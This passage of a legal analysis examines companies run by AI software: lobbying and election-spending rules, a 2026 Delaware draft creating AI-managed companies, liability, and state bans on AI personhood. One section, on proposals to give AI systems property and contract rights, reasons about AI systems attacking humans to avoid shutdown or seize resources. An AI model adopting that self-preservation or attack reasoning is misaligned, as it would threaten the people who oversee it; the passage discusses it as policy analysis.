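**Lobbying** means contacting legislators or officials to influence what they do. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court repeated that corporations have a right to petition lawmakers. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires many organisations to register and report what they spend on lobbying, but it defines a lobbyist as an individual paid to make lobbying contacts. If the pump company hires a human lobbyist, the Act applies as usual. If its program instead emails all 535 members of Congress every morning, the company may have no lobbyist under the Act and therefore no duty to register. Congress probably did not intend that result and could easily correct it.

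**Independent election spending** pays for messages that support or oppose candidates without coordination with a campaign. *Citizens United* protects this spending because the majority thought it did not create the risk of a corrupt exchange. Companies can also give unlimited sums to "super PACs", political committees that spend only in this way. Spending stops being independent if the company arranges the message with a candidate. This could happen by accident if the company's program and a campaign's program exchanged plans about where to advertise, and regulators could then treat the spending as a donation.

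**Direct donations** to federal candidates are illegal for corporations, and *Citizens United* did not change that. Many states let companies donate to state candidates. Whether an LLC can donate to federal candidates depends partly on how it is taxed. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) treats an LLC that chooses corporate taxation as a corporation, so it cannot donate. If an LLC has one human member and has not chosen corporate taxation, the donation counts as the member's own. An LLC taxed as a partnership must attribute its donation to its members. An LLC with no members has nobody to attribute a donation to, so it probably cannot lawfully donate to federal candidates.

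### A controller with no nationality

Federal law forbids foreign nationals to donate or spend money in connection with any federal, state or local election in the United States. The ban covers foreign governments and political parties, people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and organisations formed abroad or with their principal place of business there. *Citizens United* left open how far Congress can go to limit foreign influence.

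The leading case on the ban is *Bluman v. FEC* (2011). Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to donate to candidates and hand out flyers for one of them. A three-judge federal court held that Congress could exclude foreign citizens from taking part in democratic self-government, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. The three-judge court also read the ban narrowly, so that it does not stop foreigners from arguing about political issues as long as they do not urge people to elect or defeat a candidate.

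A program is not a foreign national, because it is neither an individual nor an organisation. A Delaware LLC that does its business in Ohio is not one either. The ban therefore does not seem to cover the pump company merely because its controller lacks American citizenship. It could still apply for other reasons:

- **The company's location.** If a company has no officers and its software runs on rented computers in Ireland and Singapore, the FEC could argue that its principal place of business is abroad. The pump company's warehouse and customers make that argument weak.
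- **The founder.** FEC rules forbid a foreign national to take part, even indirectly, in a company's decisions about election spending. A French founder who programmed the company to oppose hostile candidates may have done so before leaving.
- **A foreign parent.** The FEC has let American subsidiaries of foreign companies spend money they earned in the United States if citizens or permanent residents make the decisions. A program is neither.

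A foreign developer's influence is harder to classify. If the company runs on a Chinese open-weight model, someone in China trained the system that chooses which candidates to oppose. It would be a stretch to say the developer took part in a decision it never knew about. But if the developer had deliberately trained the model to favour certain policies, it would have influenced many companies' spending at once, and the FEC's rule could reasonably apply.

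In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (AOSI), the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Court held that this requirement violated American groups' freedom of speech. The groups then asked for the same protection for their affiliates abroad, which often shared their names and logos. The Court refused by five votes to three, holding that a legally separate foreign affiliate does not acquire the First Amendment rights of an American group.

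This decision gives weight to where a company was formed and to its separate legal identity, which helps the pump company. A Marshall Islands company that did its business abroad would have no First Amendment rights, even if it were run by a copy of the same program. In her concurrence, Barrett cites *AOSI* but asks whether formal structure is always enough. She suggests that an American platform might lose some protection if foreign executives made its decisions about content. If courts start asking who really makes a company's decisions, a company controlled by foreigners, or by no person at all, could find its speech rights harder to defend.

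*Bluman* could support either side. The judges described American corporations as members of the country's political community, and that description seems to cover a Delaware LLC. But they excluded foreigners because self-government is reserved for members of that community, and a lawmaker could argue that a program is even less a part of it than a Canadian lawyer living in New York.

Congress has more freedom to regulate who controls a company than what the company says. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used a less demanding test because the law was aimed at foreign control and the collection of Americans' data. Courts might give similar treatment to a law requiring every company to have a human controller, but they would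 not extend it to a law forbidding software-run companies to discuss politics.

### An advertisement against a bill

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require every company to have a human who can overrule its software. The pump company, a Delaware LLC with no members, would have to spend $90,000 a year to comply. Its program allocates $40,000 for a television advertisement: "The Human Control Bill will raise the price of your pumps. Call Senator Jones and tell her to vote no."

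If the advertisement runs when no election is near, the company does not have to report it to the FEC. The advertisement is also not a lobbying contact, because it addresses the public. But the television station must keep a public record of who bought an advertisement about national legislation, including a contact person and a list of the buyer's chief executives or directors. The company can give its bookkeeper as the contact, but it has no chief executives or directors to list, and the station is free to refuse the advertisement.

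If the same advertisement reaches 50,000 people in Senator Jones's state three weeks before her primary, it becomes an "electioneering communication". The company has spent more than $10,000, so it must report to the FEC within 24 hours. The report must identify any person who exercises "direction or control" over the company's activities. The company may truthfully answer that no person does, in which case voters would learn nothing about the program from the report. A representative, who could be the bookkeeper, must also say on screen or in a voice-over that the company is responsible for the advertisement.

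If the program changes the last line to "Vote against Senator Jones", the company must file a different report and certify, under penalty of perjury, that it did not coordinate with a candidate. A program cannot commit perjury, so a human would have to sign the certification. A careful bookkeeper would first search the program's messages for any contact with the senator's opponent.

The company could object that these rules violate its freedom of speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous election leaflets after a woman had distributed some opposing a school tax. *Citizens United*, however, upheld disclosure rules for election advertisements by eight votes to one. Anonymity matters partly because it protects unpopular people from retaliation, and a company without people has nobody to threaten.

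The foreign-national ban does not apply to the first version, because under *Bluman* even a foreigner could buy it. The ban could apply to the version that urges a vote against Senator Jones if the French founder had planned such spending. Whether it applies to the version that ran before the primary is unclear, because the statute covers electioneering communications but *Bluman* exempted arguments about issues.

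Now suppose Congress goes further and forbids any company without human control to buy advertisements about legislation. The result would depend on which theory a court followed:

| Theory | Does it protect the first advertisement? |
|---|---|
| Listeners are entitled to speech whatever its source | Yes |
| Companies are associations of citizens | No, because this one has no members |
| Speech needs a human's expressive choice | Perhaps, if the founder told the program to oppose such laws; no, if the founder told it only to make a profit |
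| The station has its own right to broadcast | Yes, if the station wants to run the advertisement |

A lower court would probably strike the ban down. *Bellotti* is the closest precedent, since it also concerned companies that paid to argue about a public measure, and lower courts must follow it until the Supreme Court narrows it. The station's rights would make the ban even harder to defend. However, a Supreme Court majority that shared Barrett's doubts could decide that *Bellotti* rests on the assumption that the speakers are human.

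The listener theory gives the company the most protection, but it also gives Congress its best argument for disclosure. A program that controlled 1,000 LLCs could have each of them spend $40 on an online advertisement against the bill, and voters might think 1,000 businesses had independently reached the same view. A law requiring every advertisement to name the program and the number of companies it controls would correct that impression without blocking any of the messages.

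## Can lawmakers grant some of these capacities and withhold others?

Lawmakers already grant companies some capacities and withhold others. A Delaware corporation can buy a warehouse but cannot take deposits. Since April 2026, Delaware has also barred any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A legislature that creates a new kind of company has even more freedom, because it can start by giving the company no powers and then add them one at a time.

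The most detailed attempt to do this for software is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage and a single member would own. AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary programme in which the state relaxes some rules so that businesses can try something new under supervision. A committee would have to approve each AIC, no test could last more than 24 months, and the Act would expire after 36 months.

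### What an AIC could and could not do

| Matter | Under the draft | An ordinary Delaware LLC |
|---|---|---|
| General powers (§ 81-204) | Anything "necessary or convenient" to its business, within a published statement of purpose | Any lawful business, unless its own agreement narrows this |
| Banking (§ 81-203) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Owning an AIC (§ 81-201) | An AIC cannot be the member of another | An LLC can own other LLCs |
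| Management (§ 81-301) | An AI agent manages the company, is legally its agent and must record every action | The manager must be a person |
| Starting lawsuits (§ 81-702) | Only the member can do so | Whoever has authority under its agreement |
| Knowledge and intent (§ 81-103) | The law presumes both | A plaintiff has to prove them |
| The owner's liability (§ 81-303) | Limited, but partly on condition that the company has enough capital | Limited, without a capital condition in the statute |
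| Having no member (§ 81-601) | The company dissolves | It has 90 days, or whatever its agreement allows, to find one |

Making the AI manager the company's agent would help suppliers, since the ordinary rules about an agent's authority would apply, but limiting the company to its stated purpose could hurt them. Suppose an AIC's statement of purpose covers selling water pumps, and its software leases ten vans to start a courier business. The company may have lacked the power to sign the leases. Under the draft, outsiders are deemed to know everything in the company's public filings, so the leasing firm could not claim it didn't know about the limit. Delaware's corporation statute protects people who deal with a corporation that exceeds its powers, but the draft has no such section. A court might still enforce the leases, since judges have long disliked the *ultra vires* doctrine, but a careful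 leasing firm would read the filing first.

The presumption of knowledge is broad. An AIC would be presumed to know any fact that its AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. That would include the fact that a pump had sparked, even if only one stored review mentioned it. Because language models are trained on much of the internet, the presumption might also cover most of what anyone has published about pump wiring. The draft does not explain what evidence would rebut the presumption.

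An AI agent would also be presumed to intend whatever an "ordinarily prudent individual" would have foreseen as the result of its acts. This presumption would help a buyer who sues an AIC for fraud under Delaware law. It would do much less for the customers who overpaid when two pricing programs agreed on $790, because their claim is federal, and Delaware cannot change what federal law requires them to prove.

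### Who can sue, and who can be hired

Under § 81-702 of the draft, "only the member may initiate and maintain an action" to enforce the company's rights. If a customer owed an AIC $12,000, the AIC's software could send reminders but could not have a lawyer file a claim until the member agreed. The draft's sponsors have described the draft a little differently. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They wrote that an AIC could sue and be sued "at the agent's direction".

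A company might be able to reconcile the two through its operating agreement. The draft bars the agreement from restricting the member's right to sue, but does not expressly bar it from sharing that right with the AI agent. The word "only" makes this reading hard to defend, however. Defending a lawsuit is different, because § 81-702 covers only actions to enforce the company's own rights. The software could presumably instruct a lawyer to answer the injured cyclist's claim as part of managing the business.

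The sandbox chapter bars an AIC from testing its business with individuals, a restriction that has had less attention but might matter more. Under § 8007, an AIC can test its business only "with a counterparty". Section 8001 defines a counterparty as an entity that enters into transactions with the AIC, and excludes individuals from the meaning of "entity". An AIC could therefore sell pumps to a plumbing company but not to a homeowner or to a plumber who trades without a company. Andon Market could not operate as an AIC, because its customers are individuals buying candles and mugs.

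It is unclear whether this restriction also stops an AIC from hiring people, such as shop assistants, since individuals cannot be counterparties. The restriction may cover only customers and suppliers, which would leave hiring as an ordinary power under § 81-204. The application form supports this reading. It includes a question about risks to people who are not counterparties, which suggests that the drafters expected an AIC to affect some of them. Alternatively, software that recruits and supervises staff may itself be the novel use of AI under test, in which case an AIC cannot try it on individuals.

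The safest course for an AIC would be to use a staffing agency, which is an entity and would employ the workers itself. But the workers might then learn little about who was directing them. An AIC has to tell its counterparties that it is a temporary test, that Delaware does not endorse it, and where they can complain. The agency would receive that notice, but the draft does not require anyone to pass it on to the workers.

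### Is the liability shield too generous?

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the proposal. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer fears an AI manager could protect owners and investors from liability for harm. He asked about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and that its justification was underdeveloped.

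These critics' case is weaker when judged by the draft's text than by summaries of it. The draft begins with the usual rule that a member does not owe the company's debts, but § 81-402 also requires the member to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and § 81-403 lets the company's creditors enforce that duty. A company is adequately capitalised if its assets are worth more than all its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State.

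Suppose the minimum is $50,000, an AIC has $100,000, and a court awards the cyclist $400,000. The company needs more than $450,000, so the member has to add over $350,000, and the cyclist can go to court to make the member do it. Read literally, the requirement protects an AIC's member less than a member of an ordinary LLC, who could let the company fail and lose only what was in it.

The member would answer that § 81-303 rules out personal liability "by way of contribution or otherwise", and that a duty to rescue the company after every accident would make the liability shield pointless. A judge would have to decide which section prevails. Legislators could settle the matter by capping what the member must add, and Comer's objection would then depend on the size of the cap and the minimum capital. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, and it permits but does not require liability insurance.

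The exceptions to the shield are also wider than their names suggest. A member is liable for using an AIC to commit a "willful" violation of law, but the draft defines this to include violations the person "should have known" about, which most lawyers would call negligence. The weak point is the word "used", because a member who sets up a pricing program, collects the profits and never looks at its messages can argue that the program broke the law by itself.

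Transparency is the other common complaint. The title of Comer's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, refers to a "Lack of Transparency". Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that, under the draft, the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that regulators receive. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez described the sandbox's purpose as testing this kind of commerce "in daylight". Regulators could see a good deal, including any record they asked an AIC's member for, but competitors, journalists and most of the people an AIC had harmed would see much less.

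Supporters reply that a recognised form makes an AI system's conduct traceable and gives injured people someone to sue, and that without one the business will move offshore. According to Spotlight Delaware, they also expect the sandbox to show how autonomous businesses operate. These are reasonable arguments, but a founder who wants to avoid supervision would not apply to a programme that requires a committee's approval, so the sandbox would mostly show how careful applicants behave. Delaware also has a financial interest. TechSpot notes that company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the fees AICs could generate.

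Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill, and her article still linked to the June text. Lawmakers will probably introduce it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. Comer's inquiry may end before then. Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and Sprunt identifies Robert Garcia as the committee's next chair (2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*).

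### Getting round the limits

The Delaware General Assembly draft closes the best-known routes to a company with no owner. Bayern's founder could not leave an AIC without an owner, because the AIC would dissolve, and two AICs could not own each other. But the draft regulates only AICs, and a founder could combine them with ordinary companies.

An AIC cannot be another AIC's member, but a Delaware LLC can. An AIC could therefore form an ordinary LLC, if its statement of purpose allowed this, and the LLC could apply to be the member of a second AIC. The draft also does not require a human to own or control the member, so Bayern's ownerless LLC could in principle apply. It would have to name an individual as its contact and an individual as its representative, but these could be the same person. The freelance bookkeeper could do both jobs without having the power to overrule anything.

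The committee could refuse such an application, and nobody could appeal, so its judgement is a more important safeguard than the list of forbidden owners. The committee would also be hard to fool repeatedly, because each test needs its own application, fee and proof of capital. Each AIC would owe an annual tax of $1,000. To obtain a thousand AICs, a program would have to persuade the same ten voting members a thousand times and pay $1 million a year in tax.

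A founder who dislikes these terms can form an ordinary LLC instead. The draft does not forbid running an LLC with software, so a company that never applies to become an AIC keeps every power the draft withholds from AICs. An AIC offers a manager whose authority is clear and possible exemptions from state licensing rules. In return, its owner gives up the freedom to leave, to change business without a filing and to sell to the public. Businesses that want to deal openly with banks and large suppliers might accept that exchange. The companies that worry LoPucki would not accept it, and Delaware could not stop them from using ordinary LLCs without changing its LLC statute too.

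### Human owners, no owners, or rights for the software itself

The A-corp, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2026, also combines AI managers with owners, but it is more definite about ownership, since the owners would be identified human beings. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. It would be a permanent form of company, and no committee would choose who may have one.

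An A-corp's digital certificate would work like the ones that websites use to prove their identity. The A-corp would have a secret key, and a public register would contain the information needed to check its signatures. If an AI agent ordered $40,000 of steel and signed the order with the key, the supplier could immediately find out which company was buying and who owned it. The certificate would not prove that the right program had placed the order, because a thief with the key could sign too. Arbel and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it would give the A-corp's managers good reason to share the key only with AI systems they trusted. Any other system that had the key could spend the company's money.

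The proposal's most ambitious claim is that property makes AI systems respond to the law. Fines can't deter a program that owns nothing, but an AI system that needs money for computing power has a reason to avoid losing it. Suppose a pump defect has a 20% chance of causing a $400,000 injury and would cost $30,000 to repair. An A-corp with $200,000 could lose everything it has, so its expected loss from ignoring the defect is $40,000, more than the repair would cost. For an A-corp with $20,000, the expected loss is only $4,000, so it would save money by leaving the defect alone, even though the danger to customers is the same.

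Property alone is therefore not enough. The claim also assumes the software plans ahead and remembers what it has learned. Luna lost track of a lateness policy it had written. A program with the same weakness might pay one judgment and then repeat the mistake that led to it. For now, the human owners are the better safeguard, because they will remember the loss and can replace the software.

Salib and Goldstein had made a bolder argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), about more capable AI systems with their own goals. They proposed giving the systems themselves, not just companies run by them, the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue when someone wrongs them. They reasoned from game theory that if people can switch off an AI system or take whatever it has at any time, the system has a reason to strike first, and people who expect this have a reason to do the same. Enforceable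 contracts would give both sides something to lose by attacking.

Suppose, for illustration, that either side could gain 100 from a successful attack, while trade would be worth 10 a year to each. Without contracts there is no trade, so peace is worth nothing to either side. With contracts that both expect to last 20 years, peace is worth 200 to each. Salib and Goldstein thought that a mere promise to leave AI systems alone would not have the same effect, because neither side could rely on it. They also showed that lawmakers could divide up the rights of a legal person, since their argument depends on private-law rights, not on a right to vote or to fund election campaigns.

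The argument can also fail if the numbers change. If AI systems became strong enough to gain 500 by attacking, or so productive that human labour was worth only 2 a year to them, peace would no longer be their better option. Owning property could bring this about sooner, because it lets a system that never dies accumulate resources. Hoel and Aguirre raise a similar worry about software-run companies, and would withhold these rights unless a human was in control. The A-corp is a partial retreat from the 2024 proposal, since it gives the property to a company that people own.

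By contrast, the Argentine government's May 2026 bill for "non-human corporations" would let AI agents run companies in which human shareholders are optional. Delaware's draft requires the member to provide capital, bring the lawsuits and manage the business if the AI agent fails. If an Argentine company had no shareholders, someone else would have to do these things, or they would not get done. The bill gives some support to Delaware's warning that software-run businesses could move abroad. An Argentine company could still reach American customers, and under the internal affairs doctrine an American court would normally apply Argentine law to decide who had the power to run it.

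### Why a ban on AI personhood may miss the company

Several states have tried to settle the matter by declaring that AI cannot be a person. The laws are short, and many also cover rivers and animals, because legislators were also reacting to campaigns for the legal rights of nature.

- **Idaho (2022):** artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho".
- **North Dakota (2023):** the word "person" does not include "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object".
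- **Utah (2024):** a governmental entity may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence.

None of these sentences mentions companies. If a program controls an LLC that owns a house in Boise, the state of Idaho has not granted the program anything. North Dakota's definition of a person shows this most clearly. It excludes software but still includes organisations, which the state defines to include corporations and LLCs, so a company run by software still counts as a person.

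A Utah court seems unlikely to accept the argument that it "recognizes" personhood in a program when it enforces an operating agreement that commits a company to follow the program's output. Courts enforce contracts that depend on a thermometer reading or a stock index without treating either as a person, and Bayern's method only requires them to enforce an agreement of this kind.

Utah's wording might cause more trouble for a supervised AIC than for an ordinary LLC. Delaware's draft makes the AI manager the company's legal agent and defines it as a "person" for that purpose. If an AIC sued a Utah customer, the customer could argue that Utah's courts may not recognise such an agent. The AIC could then rely on the older rule that software is a company's tool, which would usually lead to the same result, but it would lose the clarity that was the main reason for becoming an AIC.

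Later proposals address companies more directly. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and from owning or controlling property. The ban on holding office would stop an AIC in Ohio from having an AI as its manager, but other algorithm-controlled companies could easily comply by giving the office to a human nominee. The ban on controlling property could be much stronger, but it would raise awkward questions about ordinary businesses, such as online shops whose software decides which goods to reorder and funds whose software buys and sells shares all day.

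A legislature that wanted its law to cover algorithm-controlled companies would have to regulate who controls companies, as Hoel and Aguirre propose. The law would not need to mention personhood.

### How far can a state cut a company's powers?

A state does not have to offer LLCs, and the Constitution does not require it to let one company own another. Legal problems arise when a state takes away powers that companies already have, or makes them give up constitutional rights in return for the remaining powers.

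*Dartmouth College* seemed to prevent a state from changing a charter after granting it. But in the same case, Justice Joseph Story suggested that a state could reserve the power to make changes when it granted the charter. States soon did this in their general statutes, and § 81-901 of Delaware's draft continues the practice. It lets the legislature amend or repeal the chapter "at any time", and any change binds every existing AIC.

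The reserved power covers the company's legal form more than its property. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company*, in the early 1880s, the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a street railway's charter, but explained that the repeal did not destroy the company's property or the debts others owed it. If Delaware abolished AICs, it could stop them from trading, but it could not keep their warehouses, which would have to go to creditors and members.

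A separate rule limits what a state can demand from companies that continue to exist. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government often cannot require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it was free to refuse. Under the 2013 *AOSI* decision, for example, Congress did not have to fund the American health groups but could not make them adopt its views as a condition of funding.

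The doctrine has long protected companies too. Arkansas once revoked the licence of any out-of-state company that took a dispute to federal court. In *Terral v. Burke Construction* (1922), the Supreme Court held that a state could not use its power to exclude companies as a way to keep them out of federal court. Under Delaware's draft, an AIC and its counterparties are deemed to agree to bring their disputes only in the state's Court of Chancery. A Pennsylvania supplier with an $80,000 claim could cite *Terral* to argue that Delaware had made it give up the federal courts. The state would reply that businesses often choose a court in advance, and that the supplier received notice before it dealt with the AIC.

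Other conditions look much safer. An AIC's member must open its records to inspection on request. This takes away some of the protection against searches, but it is closely connected to supervising an experiment. A rule that an AIC may not own another AIC takes away no constitutional right. By contrast, a rule that an AIC must accept whatever price a county offers for its warehouse would be very hard to defend.

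### Montana and Hawaii test the argument on elections

Campaigners against corporate money in politics have built a strategy on the difference between powers and rights. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, set it out in 2025. *Citizens United* prevents lawmakers from restricting a company's right to spend money on elections. But a company can act only if state law gives it the power, and existing statutes give companies every power an individual has. A state could withdraw all those powers and grant them again without the power to spend money on elections. On this view, the state would not be restricting speech, because the company would have no power to engage in it.

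Supporters in Montana drafted a constitutional amendment on this model, which would also have applied to companies from other states that do business there. The Montana Supreme Court blocked it in January 2026, ruling that it combined changes that voters are entitled to vote on separately. The court did not decide whether the idea complied with the First Amendment. Supporters then redrafted the measure as an ordinary statute. Hawaii's legislature took up a bill on the same model in 2026.

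The argument is clever, and Justice William Rehnquist made a version of it in his dissent in *Bellotti*, reasoning that a state need not give a business corporation political powers it does not need for its commercial purposes. But no other justice joined his opinion, and in *Citizens United* the majority wrote that a state cannot demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in exchange for the advantages it gives to corporations. The Supreme Court has already ruled against Montana once on the subject, striking down its century-old ban on corporate election spending in 2012 in a short unsigned opinion, by five votes to four.

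A court that follows these decisions would probably treat the new measures as restrictions on speech. If a state could avoid the First Amendment by redefining companies' powers, it could presumably also create newspaper companies without the power to criticise the governor. Moore's side can answer that a newspaper company, unlike a pump company, exists to publish. But the rule would then depend on the company's purpose, and *Bellotti* rejected a rule of that kind. The Massachusetts law in that case let companies spend money on a ballot question only if the question materially affected their business.

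Delaware's draft could raise the same issue by accident. An AIC has only the powers that serve its statement of purpose. If a pump-selling AIC paid for an advertisement about abortion, the Secretary of State could decide the advertisement was outside the company's purpose and order the company to dissolve. The Secretary could do the same to any AIC whose conduct seemed "harmful to the interests of this State". The draft allows an appeal to the committee but not to a court. But a state statute cannot prevent a federal court from hearing a constitutional claim, so the AIC's member could sue there.

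A company without people would have to rely mainly on its listeners' rights to defend such an advertisement. An AIC would be better placed because the draft requires it to have a member. If that member were a person, or a company with people in it, and had approved the advertisement, it could argue that Delaware was punishing the member's own speech.
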